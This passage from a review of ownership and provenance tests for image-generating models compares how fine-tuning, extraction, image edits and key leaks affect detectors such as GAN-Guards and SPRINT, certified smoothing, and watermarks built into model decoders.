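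### Why 1,000 images may be worth far fewer

The calculations so far treat each image as independent evidence. This is reasonable in Hu and Pang's experiments, where every image comes from its own random latent code. But a rival's public gallery may contain many versions of the same picture, and somebody has usually chosen which ones to publish.

Sadasivan and colleagues raise the same objection for text, because sentences in a document are related and a teacher can't easily ask a student for several more essays. Chakraborty and colleagues had extended their result to related samples, where more samples are needed when the related groups are larger or the relationship is stronger.

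A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If m images come in groups of c, and the labels of two images in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the batch is worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

independent images. For 1,000 images in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.5, this is only about 95. In the table above, moving from 1,000 images to 100 cut the chance of detecting a model with a true rate of 92% from 99% to 72%.

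Even perfectly independent images in a batch come from the same model. Suppose honest models have an average true rate of 50%, and individual models typically differ from that by 5 percentage points. For an owner who doesn't know the suspect's own rate, this has the same effect as a correlation of 0.01 between all the images in the batch. By the same formula, a batch from one model, however large, would be worth at most 100 independent images as evidence about honest models in general.

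### The best test is out of reach

The owner would need to know both distributions exactly to calculate the weights in the best possible test. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) makes this point about Chakraborty and colleagues' result, which assumes known distributions and independent samples. Schnell argues that neither human nor AI writing has a single distribution, because a novelist and a schoolchild write differently and AI writing varies with the model and the prompt. Honest models also differ from one another, so a test that perfectly separates the thief's images from one honest model's may still confuse them with another's.

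With enough samples, a test can also detect differences too small to rule out theft. An extracted model is never identical to its target, so a good test will eventually tell them apart, just as it will tell apart two independently trained models. The owner needs to know whether the suspect resembles the target more than an independent model would. Large samples are a particular risk for methods like Huang and colleagues' discriminator test, which treats the absence of a difference as the sign of theft. Its fixed AUC threshold of 60% avoids the problem by tolerating small differences, but a test based only on statistical significance would eventually clear every extracted model.

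The theory also shows only that a good test exists for the thief's altered images. The GAN-Guards classifier was trained on unaltered images, so it may not be that test.

Detectors may be unable to use some differences between machine and human text. Language models choose their "random" words with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret number into a long sequence. Sadasivan and colleagues explain that this makes the true TV between the two kinds of text almost 1, because the program can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. But no practical detector could recognise that fraction without the secret number, so they prove a version of their limit for detectors that run in a reasonable time, for which the pseudorandomness makes almost no difference.

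Knowing the TV in advance would also help an owner work out how many images to collect. Sadasivan and colleagues call estimating it for real text extremely challenging, because there are too many possible texts to count. They instead sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. By the data-processing inequality, this can hide differences but can't create them, so apart from sampling error the result is a lower bound on the TV. For images, the gap between the true rates at which a classifier flags stolen and honest samples gives a similar lower bound. If the gap is large, the owner knows that a modest batch will do. If it is small, the thief may have removed the evidence, or it may still be there and the classifier can't detect it.

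## Does changing the model hide its origin better than changing its samples?

Fine-tuning a stolen model on new photographs hid its origin far better than any image edit Hu and Pang tried. Their strongest mix of noise, blur and compression lowered the GAN-Guards score by less than ten percentage points, while fine-tuning lowered it by roughly 50 to 70. Other changes to the model, such as extracting it several times, barely affected the score. Some newer tests for diffusion models still work after fine-tuning, but they require the suspect model's weights or its responses to chosen prompts, so released samples alone are not enough.

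A thief who changes the model only has to do the work once, and every later image comes out altered without a filter. The images also need not look grainy or soft, so customers may not notice the change.

### Extracting the model again and again

A thief can train a second model on the stolen model's images, a third on the second's, and so on. Hu and Pang followed such a chain for four generations, starting from their SNGAN face generator. GAN-Guards scored almost 100% on every generation, while the score for Yu and colleagues' hidden string fell steadily. Each copy probably reproduces the string imperfectly and passes its errors on to the next.

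Natural flaws may last longer because extraction can exaggerate them, as it did with the target's shortage of rare faces in the 2021 experiments. But the classifier may also have detected general signs of training on generated images, which all four generations share. If so, it would give them high scores whatever their origin. Extracting an independently trained model through four generations would test this, but Hu and Pang report no such experiment.

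Repeated extraction also lowers the stolen model's quality somewhat. One round worsened the FID from 20.25 to 27.60, and further rounds probably worsen it more, although Hu and Pang give no figures for them.

### Releasing an unfinished copy

Developers usually save snapshots of a model as it trains. A thief could release an early snapshot of an extracted model, hoping that it has not yet picked up the target's traits. Hu and Pang tested eight snapshots, whose FID against the target ranged from 22 for the worst to 2 for the best. The ownership test's score dipped slightly at first, never below 98%, and then returned to 100%.

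Even poor matches scored above 98%, so the score evidently doesn't measure how closely a copy matches its target overall. Perhaps a GAN picks up the relevant traits early in its training. Or this classifier may label unfinished GANs "stolen" regardless of their origin. Hu and Pang chose the best-performing versions of their honest models as suspects, so the experiment doesn't rule this out.

### Fine-tuning on new photographs

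For the fine-tuning attack, Hu and Pang continued training all of the stolen model's weights on photographs that the target had never seen, from the same collection as the target's training photographs. The table gives the resulting GAN-Guards scores from the 2023 version.

| Target model | Copied, then fine-tuned | Extracted, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SNGAN, faces | 40.10% | 28.00% |
| SNGAN, churches | 50.50% | 46.40% |
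| StyleGAN, faces | 35.90% | 49.40% |

GAN-Guards missed all six models. The logo and the hidden string did even worse, scoring 0% on both fine-tuned SNGAN face models. The remaining scores of 28% to 50% are weak evidence of theft, because models that were not stolen also score above zero.

Hu and Pang give two reasons for the failures. Fine-tuning teaches the generator to imitate a new set of images, so its output stops resembling the target's. Neural networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier behaviour that it does not reinforce. Fine-tuning on the new photographs does not train the generator to keep a logo or a hidden string.

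This also explains why extraction left the score high. An extracted model has entirely new weights, but it learns from the target's images and is rewarded for copying their flaws. A fine-tuned copy starts with the target's weights but then learns from photographs without those flaws. In these experiments, the images a model last trained on seem to have affected its GAN-Guards score more than the source of its weights did.

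However, the thief needed 20,000 suitable face photographs for this attack, as many as the owner had used to train the target. Hu and Pang trained one of their honest models from scratch on the same 20,000 photographs, and it reached an FID of 17.84, slightly better than the target's 20.25. A thief with that many photographs could therefore have made an equally good model without stealing anything. Theft is more attractive to someone with fewer photographs or little computing power, but fine-tuning on a small set might leave more of the target's traits intact.

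Hu and Pang don't report how long they fine-tuned the models or how good the resulting images were. Tracking the score during fine-tuning would show how much training the attack needs. A few minutes would be easy for a thief, but the theft would gain them little if the score took nearly as long to drop below the threshold as training a new model.

The 2025 article also mentions excellent results against "transfer learning attacks", but its main text doesn't explain how these differ from fine-tuning. The article still lists fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

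### When does a stolen model become a different model?

Hu and Pang write that the failure made them think about the "ownership boundary" of a GAN, but they don't propose where it should lie. If a thief fine-tunes a copied model for one step, it is still almost identical to the target. After millions of steps on new photographs, it may be no more like the target than a model that wasn't copied, though no single step turns it into a different model.

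One option is to define a derived model by its history, so that anything built from stolen weights always counts as derived. A test on samples can't always enforce this definition. By Yao's limit, if fine-tuning makes the stolen model's images statistically the same as an honest model's, no test on images alone can tell the two models apart.

A rule based on resemblance is easier to test. Under it, the suspect would count as a different model once its images were no closer to the target's than an independent model's are. GAN-Guards roughly applies this rule. But a thief can escape it by training the stolen model for longer, while still benefiting from the head start.

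A third option is to measure that head start by training a new model from scratch with the thief's data and computing budget and comparing it with the thief's model. If the new model is just as good, little of the stolen value remains. This measure seems closest to what the owner lost, but usually only the thief knows what data and computing power went into the thief's model.

*Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026) sets the task of telling apart fine-tuned versions of one text-to-image model, SDXL, from their images, in order to credit the right version and identify misuse. *CSF* (2026) instead traces 13 fine-tuned text-to-image models back to their base families. It uses prompts that leave details open, so that each model's images reflect its own tendencies. For every variant, the test picked the correct family more often than all the others combined. The signal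 was weaker for a model fully retrained on realistic photographs and for one made by merging several models. *CSF* needs answers to its own prompts, so the owner couldn't run it on a batch of images the rival had already released.

### Checking whether the suspect remembers private images

*Membership is Ownership* looks for evidence that the suspect model has memorized training images that the owner has kept secret. Fine-tuning may not erase this evidence so easily.

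The examiner adds noise to a secret image x, has the suspect model predict the noise, and subtracts the prediction to get a reconstruction x̂₀. The error is

$$e_t(x)=\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}_0\rVert^2}{H\,W\,C}$$

where t sets the amount of noise, and H, W and C are the image's height, width and number of colour channels. The examiner repeats this at 50 randomly chosen noise levels and takes the 25th percentile of the errors. If the result is below a threshold for that image, the image counts as recognised. The threshold is set so that a model should "recognise" only one in 1,000 images that it never trained on.

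With 5,000 secret images, about five would be recognised by chance, and 20 recognised images would meet the test's significance level of one in a million. The owner's model must also reconstruct the secret images much better than public models do, which guards against choosing images that any model could reconstruct easily.

The table shows how many of the training images each model recognised. The target was a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

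| Change to the stolen model | Training images recognised | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 0.982 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.4% | 0.981 |
| Fine-tuning aimed at the output distribution | 75.5% | 0.982 |
| Weak noise added to the weights | 74.4% | 0.981 |
| Stronger noise added to the weights | 79.6% | 0.976 |
| New model trained on its images | 0.0% | 0.492 |

Fine-tuning made almost no difference, but it was probably much milder than in Hu and Pang's experiments. Both kinds of fine-tuning lasted only 500 steps, whereas the new model in the last row trained for 100,000. The signal also survived when the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 2,000 steps using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. These tests don't show whether the model would still retain the secret images after long retraining on a large new collection.

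The last row is a case of model extraction, or distillation. The researchers generated 50,000 images with the stolen model and trained a new model on them from scratch. The verdict "rejected" means that the test rejected the owner's claim, because it found no sign that the new model had memorized the secret images. It does not mean that the new model's origin was legitimate. The new model learned everything from the stolen one, but was never trained on the secret images themselves.

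A thief with a copied model could evade the test in *Membership is Ownership* with one round of extraction, while GAN-Guards still recognised a GAN after four. Hu and Pang would call this a missed theft, but *Membership is Ownership* defines its task more narrowly, as detecting modified copies of stolen weights, and treats distillation as a borderline case. Distillation can leave other evidence, which the test in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* looks for without needing the teacher's training data.

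The test in *Membership is Ownership* requires full access to the weights of both models. In the paper's scenario, a court or similar authority examines them. A positive result would not by itself prove that someone took the owner's model, because a new model trained on stolen copies of the secret images could also test positive.

### Prompts that keep producing the same picture

*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* describes a method that needs less access. A text-to-image model normally produces a different picture each time it starts from new random noise. But a few prompts, often ones linked to training images the model has memorised, produce nearly the same picture every time, which the researchers call collapsed generation. The prompts that collapse vary from model to model, so they can serve as a fingerprint.

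The owner picks four such prompts and requests four pictures for each, 16 in all. For each prompt, the test calculates the average similarity s between all pairs of the K = 4 pictures:

$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}s(x_i,x_j)$$

It then averages the four results and compares them with the similarity that 50 ordinary prompts produce on the owner's own model. A p-value below 0.0001 counts as a match. The table gives results for the version of the test that uses only text prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the owner's model.

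| Suspect, or change made by the thief | p-value |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.55 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Realistic Vision, a fine-tuned model | 5.00 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Deliberate, a fine-tuned model | 6.50 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Smallest 30% of weights removed | 2.98 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Prompts reworded by a language model | 1.34 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Prompt's internal representation adjusted | 2.33 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Starting noise adjusted | 2.24 × 10⁻⁶ |

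All of these count as matches. The last two changes, which both target collapse directly, came closest to defeating the test. A second version of the test, which feeds specially calculated inputs into the suspect's software, failed once, on a model called DeciDiffusion after the researchers had removed 30% of its weights. By then the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures.

The tiny p-values overstate the certainty. Fifty ordinary prompts are too few to measure a probability near 1 in 10²⁰ directly, so the figure depends on an assumed bell-shaped distribution. The p-value also describes how ordinary prompts behave on the owner's model, not the probability of falsely accusing an honest company, whose model might have memorised the same popular picture.

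The researchers addressed this partly by training four small diffusion models that differed only in their random seeds. Each set of fingerprints matched its own model much more strongly than the other three. To make collapse more common, they had shown all four models the same 500 images about ten times as often as the rest, so the effect may be weaker in normal training.

The match with Stable Diffusion 1.5 raises another problem. The paper treats version 1.5 as a fine-tuned derivative of 1.4, but according to the models' public documentation, the developers trained both from version 1.2. If the fingerprint comes from a shared ancestor, it can't show which descendant a suspect model was copied from, or whether the suspect's maker legally started from the ancestor itself.

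The owner needs a service that accepts written prompts and returns several pictures for each. A public gallery isn't enough, because nobody is likely to have published four pictures for each of the owner's secret prompts. The paper also doesn't test edits to the finished pictures or extraction, where a new model is trained on the target's outputs for ordinary prompts. Such a model might never learn which special prompts collapse.

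Tests that use prompts may also be vulnerable to changes in how the model processes them. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a test for LoRA add-ons that also identified some fully fine-tuned models. The test was less reliable when fine-tuning had also changed the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers for the image generator.

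### Family traits in ordinary images

Ordinary images can also carry signs of a model's ancestry. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained a classifier to identify which generator made an image, without using information about which generators were related. The paper then averaged the classifier's internal features for each of 27 generators and grouped the generators with the most similar averages. Five versions of SDXL were close together, while Stable Diffusion 3.5, which was trained from scratch with new components, stood apart.

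This suggests that common forms of fine-tuning leave some traits of the model family in the images, unlike the heavy retraining that defeated GAN-Guards. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Training Data Provenance Verification*, studied a less direct case, image classifiers trained on a generator's pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA on 10,000 photographs, then trained 64 classifiers on pictures from the fine-tuned model. Their test, which queries the classifiers, still flagged 62 of them.

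That figure overstates how well the test works, because a test that wrongly flags many suspects as stolen will also catch most of the stolen ones. On this image collection, the test was right about 79% of suspects on average across four generators. Labeling every suspect as not stolen would have been right 80% of the time, since four in five were not stolen.

Grouping generators by family carries a similar risk of false accusations. Generators can leave related traces because they share base weights or an autoencoder, the component that converts between images and the compressed form in which many diffusion models work. Models from two honest companies could therefore look related because they use the same public autoencoder. Before treating a resemblance as a sign of theft, an owner would have to compare the suspect model with models built without theft from the same public parts.

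## Can a test be built to withstand obfuscation?

Owners can make a test much harder to defeat, but no known design survives every alteration that leaves a usable image. The strongest published results come from SPRINT, an attribution method that uses a secret key. Attacks on it succeeded on fewer than 3% of images as long as the key stayed secret. Some other defences are mathematically guaranteed to work, but only against very small changes. Watermarks built into the model can survive fairly heavy editing, but the owner has to add them before the theft.

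### How a secret key changes the task

Yao and Juarez tested SPRINT on the 12 face generators they had used to study public attribution methods, most of which had failed against attackers who knew how the methods worked. The tester chooses a secret key. For each generator, a standard cryptographic function uses the key and the generator's name to pick 32 positions among the 196,608 colour values of an image. A neural network then learns, from that generator's images alone, to predict the values at those positions from the whole image.

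The network's input image still contains the 32 values, but the network compresses the image into 512 numbers before making its predictions, so it can't easily copy the values. It probably relies on how the colours in that generator's images depend on one another. Other generators' images follow slightly different patterns, so its predictions for them are worse.

To find the source of an image x, the tester calculates an error for each generator j:

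$$e_j(x)=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32}\left(\hat{x}_{j,k}-x_{j,k}\right)^2$$

Here x with subscripts j and k is the actual value at the kth secret position for generator j, and the same symbol with a hat is the network's prediction. SPRINT attributes each image to the generator with the lowest error, and was right for 99.17% of unaltered images. It was right for 98.83% on a harder set of six StyleGAN2 models, which differed only in the amount of training data and in how the developers had varied it.

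The small number of positions is deliberate, because a network that rebuilt the whole image would mostly learn what faces look like, which is similar for every generator. An attacker could also imitate that task without the key.

### What the 0.54% figure means

The table shows the percentage of correctly attributed images on which removal succeeded, for SPRINT and two of the public methods on the 12 generators. The calculated attacks could change each colour value by up to 5% of the brightness range, twice the limit in the earlier study.

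| | Accuracy before attack | Strongest informed attack | Surrogate | Worst generic edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRINT | 99.17 | 0.54 (key guessed) | 1.02 | 1.24 (blur) |
| ResNet-50 network | 98.38 | 100.00 (full access) | 89.83 | 48.42 (resizing) |
| Distance from real images, in pixel values | 64.24 | 95.36 (full access) | 2.92 | 1.83 (blur) |

The 0.54% and the 100% are not comparable, because only the attacker of the ResNet-50 method had full access. The SPRINT attacker knew the method and the candidate generators and could build similar detectors, but had to guess the key. A random guess contains any of the 32 correct positions only about once in 190 tries. The attacker's detectors therefore predict different values from the real detector, and changes that defeat them have little effect on the real one. Yao and Juarez count an attack on the real detector as theft of the key, which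 their security claim does not cover.

The surrogate results are a fairer comparison because the attacker had no access to the method in either case. On these, SPRINT did far better (1.02% against 89.83%).

But secrecy can't fully explain SPRINT's robustness, so something about the prediction task itself must also contribute. Resizing changes every part of the image, whether or not the attacker knows which positions matter, yet it succeeded against SPRINT on only 0.09% of images, compared with almost half for ResNet-50.

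### What happens when part of the key leaks

Yao and Juarez repeated the informed attack after telling the attacker some of the true positions.

| Positions known | Removal succeeded | Forgery succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.54% | 0.10% |
| 4 of 32 | 0.92% | 0.14% |
| 8 of 32 | 1.20% | 0.18% |
| 16 of 32 | 16.42% | 3.18% |
| 24 of 32 | 28.62% | 5.50% |
| 32 of 32 | 68.90% | 36.88% |

Leaking a quarter of the positions hardly matters, but leaking half does. In a batch test with a 90% threshold, like the one in GAN-Guards, removal on 16.42% of images would be enough to hide a theft. Even the attacker who knew all 32 positions had to train imitation networks, so someone who obtained the real networks would presumably do better than 68.90%.

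Hiding part of an existing public fingerprint worked much less well. Yao and Juarez took a method that describes each image by 63 statistics of JPEG-style patterns and let the attacker see only 32 of them. Attacks on the visible 32 still succeeded on 76% of images. The surrogate attack doesn't use the statistics, so it succeeded on 92%, as before. With only four visible, the two success rates fell to 40% and 62%, but accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 93.57% to 36.48%.

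That collapse is odd, because hiding numbers from an attacker shouldn't affect a tester who still uses all 63. The weakened versions may have left some of the numbers out, in which case the experiment is better evidence about small fingerprints than about secret ones.

### Would SPRINT recognise a stolen model?

An ownership test has to decide whether images come from one particular model, without a complete list of alternatives. Yao and Juarez tested this with the six StyleGAN2 models. They trained a network on images from one model and accepted any image whose error was below a threshold, which they set using that model's images alone. The average AUC was 99.30%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the model's own images, the test wrongly accepted 2.2% of images from the other five models.

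The error rate varied a lot between models, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Most mistakes involved a few pairs of models, especially pairs that differed mainly in the amount of training data. Splitting the 32 predictions into four groups of eight, each with its own output network, also helped. With a single group, the test wrongly accepted 8.5% of images at the same threshold.

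These results are very good for detecting a physical copy. About 950 of 1,000 outputs would pass if the thief had not altered them, compared with a few dozen from a closely related model.

However, SPRINT may well reject an extracted model, because it can tell apart models with the same architecture and much the same training photographs. This sensitivity helps when checking whether a company is running the model it claims to run, which is the use Yao and Juarez had in mind, but it could cause an owner looking for an extracted model to miss thefts. The owner could perhaps add images from a substitute model to the network's training set, as in GAN-Guards, but the network might then be worse at rejecting models that were not stolen.

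All the experiments used face generators. The attackers could not submit altered images to the detector repeatedly and learn from its answers, and, as in the earlier study, they had no access to the generators' weights. Nobody tried to fool the single-model version of the test by altering images. Yao and Juarez say that their results don't rule out a better surrogate.

### Training on altered images

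GAN-Guards has no key, and Hu and Pang trained its classifier only on unaltered images. The easiest improvement would be to randomly blur, compress or crop images during training (data augmentation), so that the classifier has to rely on traces that survive these changes. The owner would need to alter images from honest and stolen models alike, or the classifier might learn to treat blur as a sign of theft.

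Augmentation helps with ordinary edits. *A Multi-View and Confusion-Guided Ensemble Framework for Robust Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) describes an attribution system for a challenge whose test images had been edited in ways the entrants didn't know. Simulating JPEG compression and greyscale conversion during training made the system substantially more robust to compressed images and images with little colour.

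Training a watermark to survive one edit can also help it survive another that was not part of the training. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a watermark against neural networks that compress an image and rebuild it, which tends to erase faint signals. When they included one such network in training, the share of bits they could read after that attack rose by more than 10%. The watermark also became more resistant to a second compression network that they had not used in training.

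However, the two networks do similar things, and a thief might choose something quite different. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that adversarial training, which adds simulated attacks to the training, protects only against those attacks. Some of the same researchers had earlier removed watermarks trained this way without visibly damaging the images. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) likewise calls augmentation "not a panacea" for robustness to editing.

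Augmentation can make part of a test less reliable. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) describes a test that runs an image backwards through part of a generator and measures two kinds of error. Training on edited images taught the network to undo the edits. This made one measure more reliable, because the network could recover the original image's internal code, but it made the other less reliable, because the edit itself now added to the error.

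An owner therefore needs to know how a test performs on edits not used to build it. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) reports attribution results separately for seen and unseen edits. It also tests combinations of edits and the processing that real platforms apply. Hu and Pang's classifier was not trained on any of the four edits they tested, so by this standard their results are more impressive than they first appear.

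### What a certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common label. A very small change to the image hardly affects the collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

The guarantee, called a certificate, holds for any change smaller than

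$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The radius r is about equal to σ when p is 84%, and about twice σ when p is 97.7%. The tester measures the size of a change by squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to software that recognises copies of known images, notes that the certificate holds however the attacker constructs the change.

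Jiang and colleagues applied smoothing to a watermark. They used HiDDeN, an existing method that hides a string of bits in an image, with 30 bits and images of 128 by 128 pixels. An image counts as marked if at least 83% of the bits match. Their smoothed decoder reads 10,000 noisy copies and takes the median share of correct bits. If somebody changes the image by less than R, that share can't fall below

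$$\sup\left\{y:\Pr\left(BA(x+\epsilon)\le y\right)\le\Phi(-R/\sigma)\right\}$$

where BA is the share of correct bits in one noisy copy and ε is the noise. When R equals σ, the fraction on the right is about 16%. So if at least 84% of the noisy copies pass the 83% threshold, no change smaller than σ can remove the mark.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything, including the hidden string and the decoder's weights. SPRINT offers no such protection once the key leaks. A similar upper limit for unmarked images can also guarantee that no change of a given size will plant the mark in an honest company's image.

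### How small the guaranteed changes are

The guarantee covers only tiny changes. Jiang and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies pass, those settings can't certify changes larger than about 3.2 times the standard deviation, or 0.32. Spread evenly over the 49,152 colour values in an image of this size, a change of 0.32 alters each value by about 0.4 of a step on the 256-step scale, assuming brightness runs from 0 to 1.

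Yao and Juarez's generic edits include mild noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. Even this would change such an image by about 1.1, more than three times the limit. Hu and Pang's experiments probably used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which would produce a change about 70 times the limit.

More noise in the smoothing raises the limit but makes the bits harder to read. Jiang and colleagues found that certified robustness was best with a moderate amount of noise. They also found that training the watermark on noisy images greatly improved certified robustness, with almost no difference in image quality.

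The certificate's limit also doesn't match what people see as a small change. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes these guarantees as covering additive changes. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it changes most of the colour values and can easily exceed the limit.

A smoothed test may still withstand changes that the certificate doesn't cover. When Jiang and colleagues lowered JPEG quality from 99 to 20, the smoothed decoder found the mark in almost every image, while the ordinary decoder missed it in up to a quarter.

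An owner could smooth GAN-Guards in much the same way. If more than 90% of the target's images were certified as "stolen" up to some size of change, no smaller alteration could hide a physical copy from the test, apart from sampling error. The owner would have to train the classifier on noisy images, and testing 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 images would take 10 million classifications. That is a lot of computation, but probably feasible for a single dispute. Jiang and colleagues used only 100 copies per image in their attack experiments to save computing time.

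A certificate can also cover changes to a model's weights. Earlier research guaranteed that a watermark in a small classifier would survive any small enough change to its weights, and *Cert-LAS* (2026) works towards the same guarantee for text-to-image diffusion models. This comes closer to addressing fine-tuning, but the guarantee again holds only if the thief changes the weights by no more than a set amount.

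### A watermark built into the generator

Jiang and colleagues used HiDDeN to mark images after the model had produced them. A thief who copies the model can skip that step, so the owner has to build the mark into the weights to protect the model against physical theft.

The 2026 watermark by Fei and colleagues does this for diffusion models. They insert a small module into the decoder, the final stage that turns the model's compressed representation into a picture, and retrain the decoder so that every picture carries a 48-bit string. Each licensed copy of the model can have its own string, which would show whose copy had leaked. About 99.5% of the bits can be read correctly from unaltered images. Fei and colleagues require at least 41 bits to match. At that threshold, every marked image passed and none of about a million wrong pairings did.

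An attacker using the compression networks had to lower the PSNR by more than 3 decibels to push the share of correct bits down to 75%. Fei and colleagues call this moderate robustness, but even that may overstate it. A drop of 3 decibels doubles the average squared pixel error, which customers might not notice if the error was small to begin with. The attacker also doesn't need to reach 75%, because a match requires about 85%.

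An owner with many images can decide each bit by majority vote. If each bit is correct in 75% of images and the errors are independent, a vote over 21 images reads it correctly more than 99% of the time. An alteration that always damages the same bits would defeat the vote. The owner would also need to test the vote on images from models that were not stolen, because the decoder might read nearly the same string from every unmarked image.

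Fei and colleagues also varied the weight given to the watermark in training. The table shows how this affected image quality and the share of correct bits.

| Weight of the watermark | PSNR (decibels) | Unaltered | After cropping | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.95 | 99.45% | 90.25% | 90.37% |
| 1 | 31.80 | 99.57% | 90.53% | 92.04% |
| 10 | 30.92 | 99.85% | 91.42% | 94.65% |

Raising the weight from lowest to highest loses about 1 decibel but increases the share of correct bits by more than four percentage points after JPEG compression. After cropping, the increase is only about one point. An owner who tested only unaltered images would see almost no benefit and might choose the lowest weight.

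Longer strings are also harder to read accurately. Kim, Min and colleagues (2023), in *WOUAF*, built a similar watermark into Stable Diffusion's decoder and could read 99% of the bits in a 32-bit string. With 128 bits, this fell to between 94% and 97%, depending on which layers carried the mark. Their method outperformed earlier methods on edited images by 11% on average.

### Does the mark survive changes to the model?

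Removing the module from the 2026 watermark made the bits unreadable but ruined the pictures, raising the FID from 24 to 185. Fine-tuning did less harm to the bits and the pictures, and more than 90% of the bits were still correct after 10,000 steps. Fei and colleagues attribute part of this robustness to a training method that repeatedly finds the small change to the weights that damages the watermark most and trains the model to withstand it.

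Averaging the weights of two licensed copies with different strings was more effective, since only about 75% of the bits then matched either customer's string. Fei and colleagues' countermeasure rearranges each copy's weights so that the copies work normally on their own but produce poor pictures when averaged, with an FID of about 79. It doesn't preserve the string. It protects a company that licenses many copies, but makes no difference to a thief who has only one.

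Fei and colleagues' 2023 watermark for GANs used random weight changes during training for a similar purpose. It kept more than 80% of its bits after about 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while two older watermarks disappeared after about 100. However, the fine-tuning used the original training photographs, while Hu and Pang's more damaging attack used new ones.

They also tested extraction, using a GAN that turns photographs into paintings in the style of Monet. A new model trained on its inputs and outputs reproduced about 79% of the bits, or 72% when the training also used a discriminator. With a 100-bit string, 79% is enough to keep both kinds of error at about one in 1,000 for a single image. A thief who has only a face generator's samples can't train on input-output pairs, so the mark may transfer less well. JPEG compression was the only edit that could make the test fail while leaving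 just a few visible flaws.

### Is an unremovable watermark possible?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without clearly reducing quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good as the original.
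- The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and enough of these changes can lead from one good output to practically any other.

To avoid false accusations, a usable test must rarely flag outputs that don't come from the marked model, so marked outputs can be only a small share of all good ones. If an attacker makes enough random changes that preserve quality, the result no longer depends on the original output. The test is then about as unlikely to flag the result as it is to flag an unrelated output. A secret key doesn't help, because the attacker needs neither the detector nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

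The final output only has to answer the same request as well as the original does, and it can show something different. This suits a thief who sells pictures of imaginary people, since one good face is worth about as much as another. The result also assumes an attacker whose models are weaker than the owner's, and a thief who has copied the owner's model is better equipped than this attacker.

Certificates don't contradict the proof. Zhang and colleagues say that a weak watermark, one that resists only a defined set of changes, may still be possible, and a certificate defines that set by the size of the change. Their proof also covers only signals that the owner has added using a random key, so it doesn't directly apply to natural fingerprints or to SPRINT, whose key selects what to measure but adds nothing to the image.

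Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks with only minor loss of quality. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, reply that the attack's assumptions often fail in practice. After they altered marked texts in up to 1,000 steps, language models could still always tell which of two starting texts each result had come from. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% of the time if we count just the cases where people confirmed that quality had survived.

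The first of these findings is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can remove a text's watermark without removing all resemblance to the original. The low success rates are better evidence that removal was hard with the tools of the time. Those tools have since improved, and Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models get better. The question is mostly open for images because the reply tested only text.

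*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) identifies, without either assumption, an exact level of corruption above which no watermark can survive. The result applies to a simplified setting where each symbol of the output is corrupted independently. Real edits change neighbouring pixels together, so the level doesn't carry over directly to a blurred or compressed picture.

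### What the owner has to do before the theft

An owner who has done nothing in advance can still use SPRINT, because it needs only images from the target model, which the owner can generate at any time. The owner could choose the key after the rival has published its pictures. A thief could not have altered those pictures to defeat a key that didn't exist yet, and if the key leaked later, the pictures the owner had already collected wouldn't be affected. Yao and Juarez don't test this, but nothing in the method seems to prevent it.

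If the test relies on natural fingerprints, the owner can also apply augmentation and smoothing after the theft, by retraining or smoothing a classifier like the one in GAN-Guards and running it again on the same evidence. With a certified watermark, the owner can add only the smoothing later. The mark must already be in the images, and the decoder works best if it was trained on noisy images from the start.

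A built-in watermark requires the most foresight, although the owner doesn't have to retrain the whole model. Kim and colleagues, and Fei and colleagues in a 2026 study, add the mark to a finished model by retraining its decoder, and can then produce a new marked copy almost instantly. But an employee who takes the weights before that step has an unmarked model, so the owner would have to add the watermark before giving many people access to the weights, not just before releasing the model to customers.

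## Do ownership tests on text survive rewriting?

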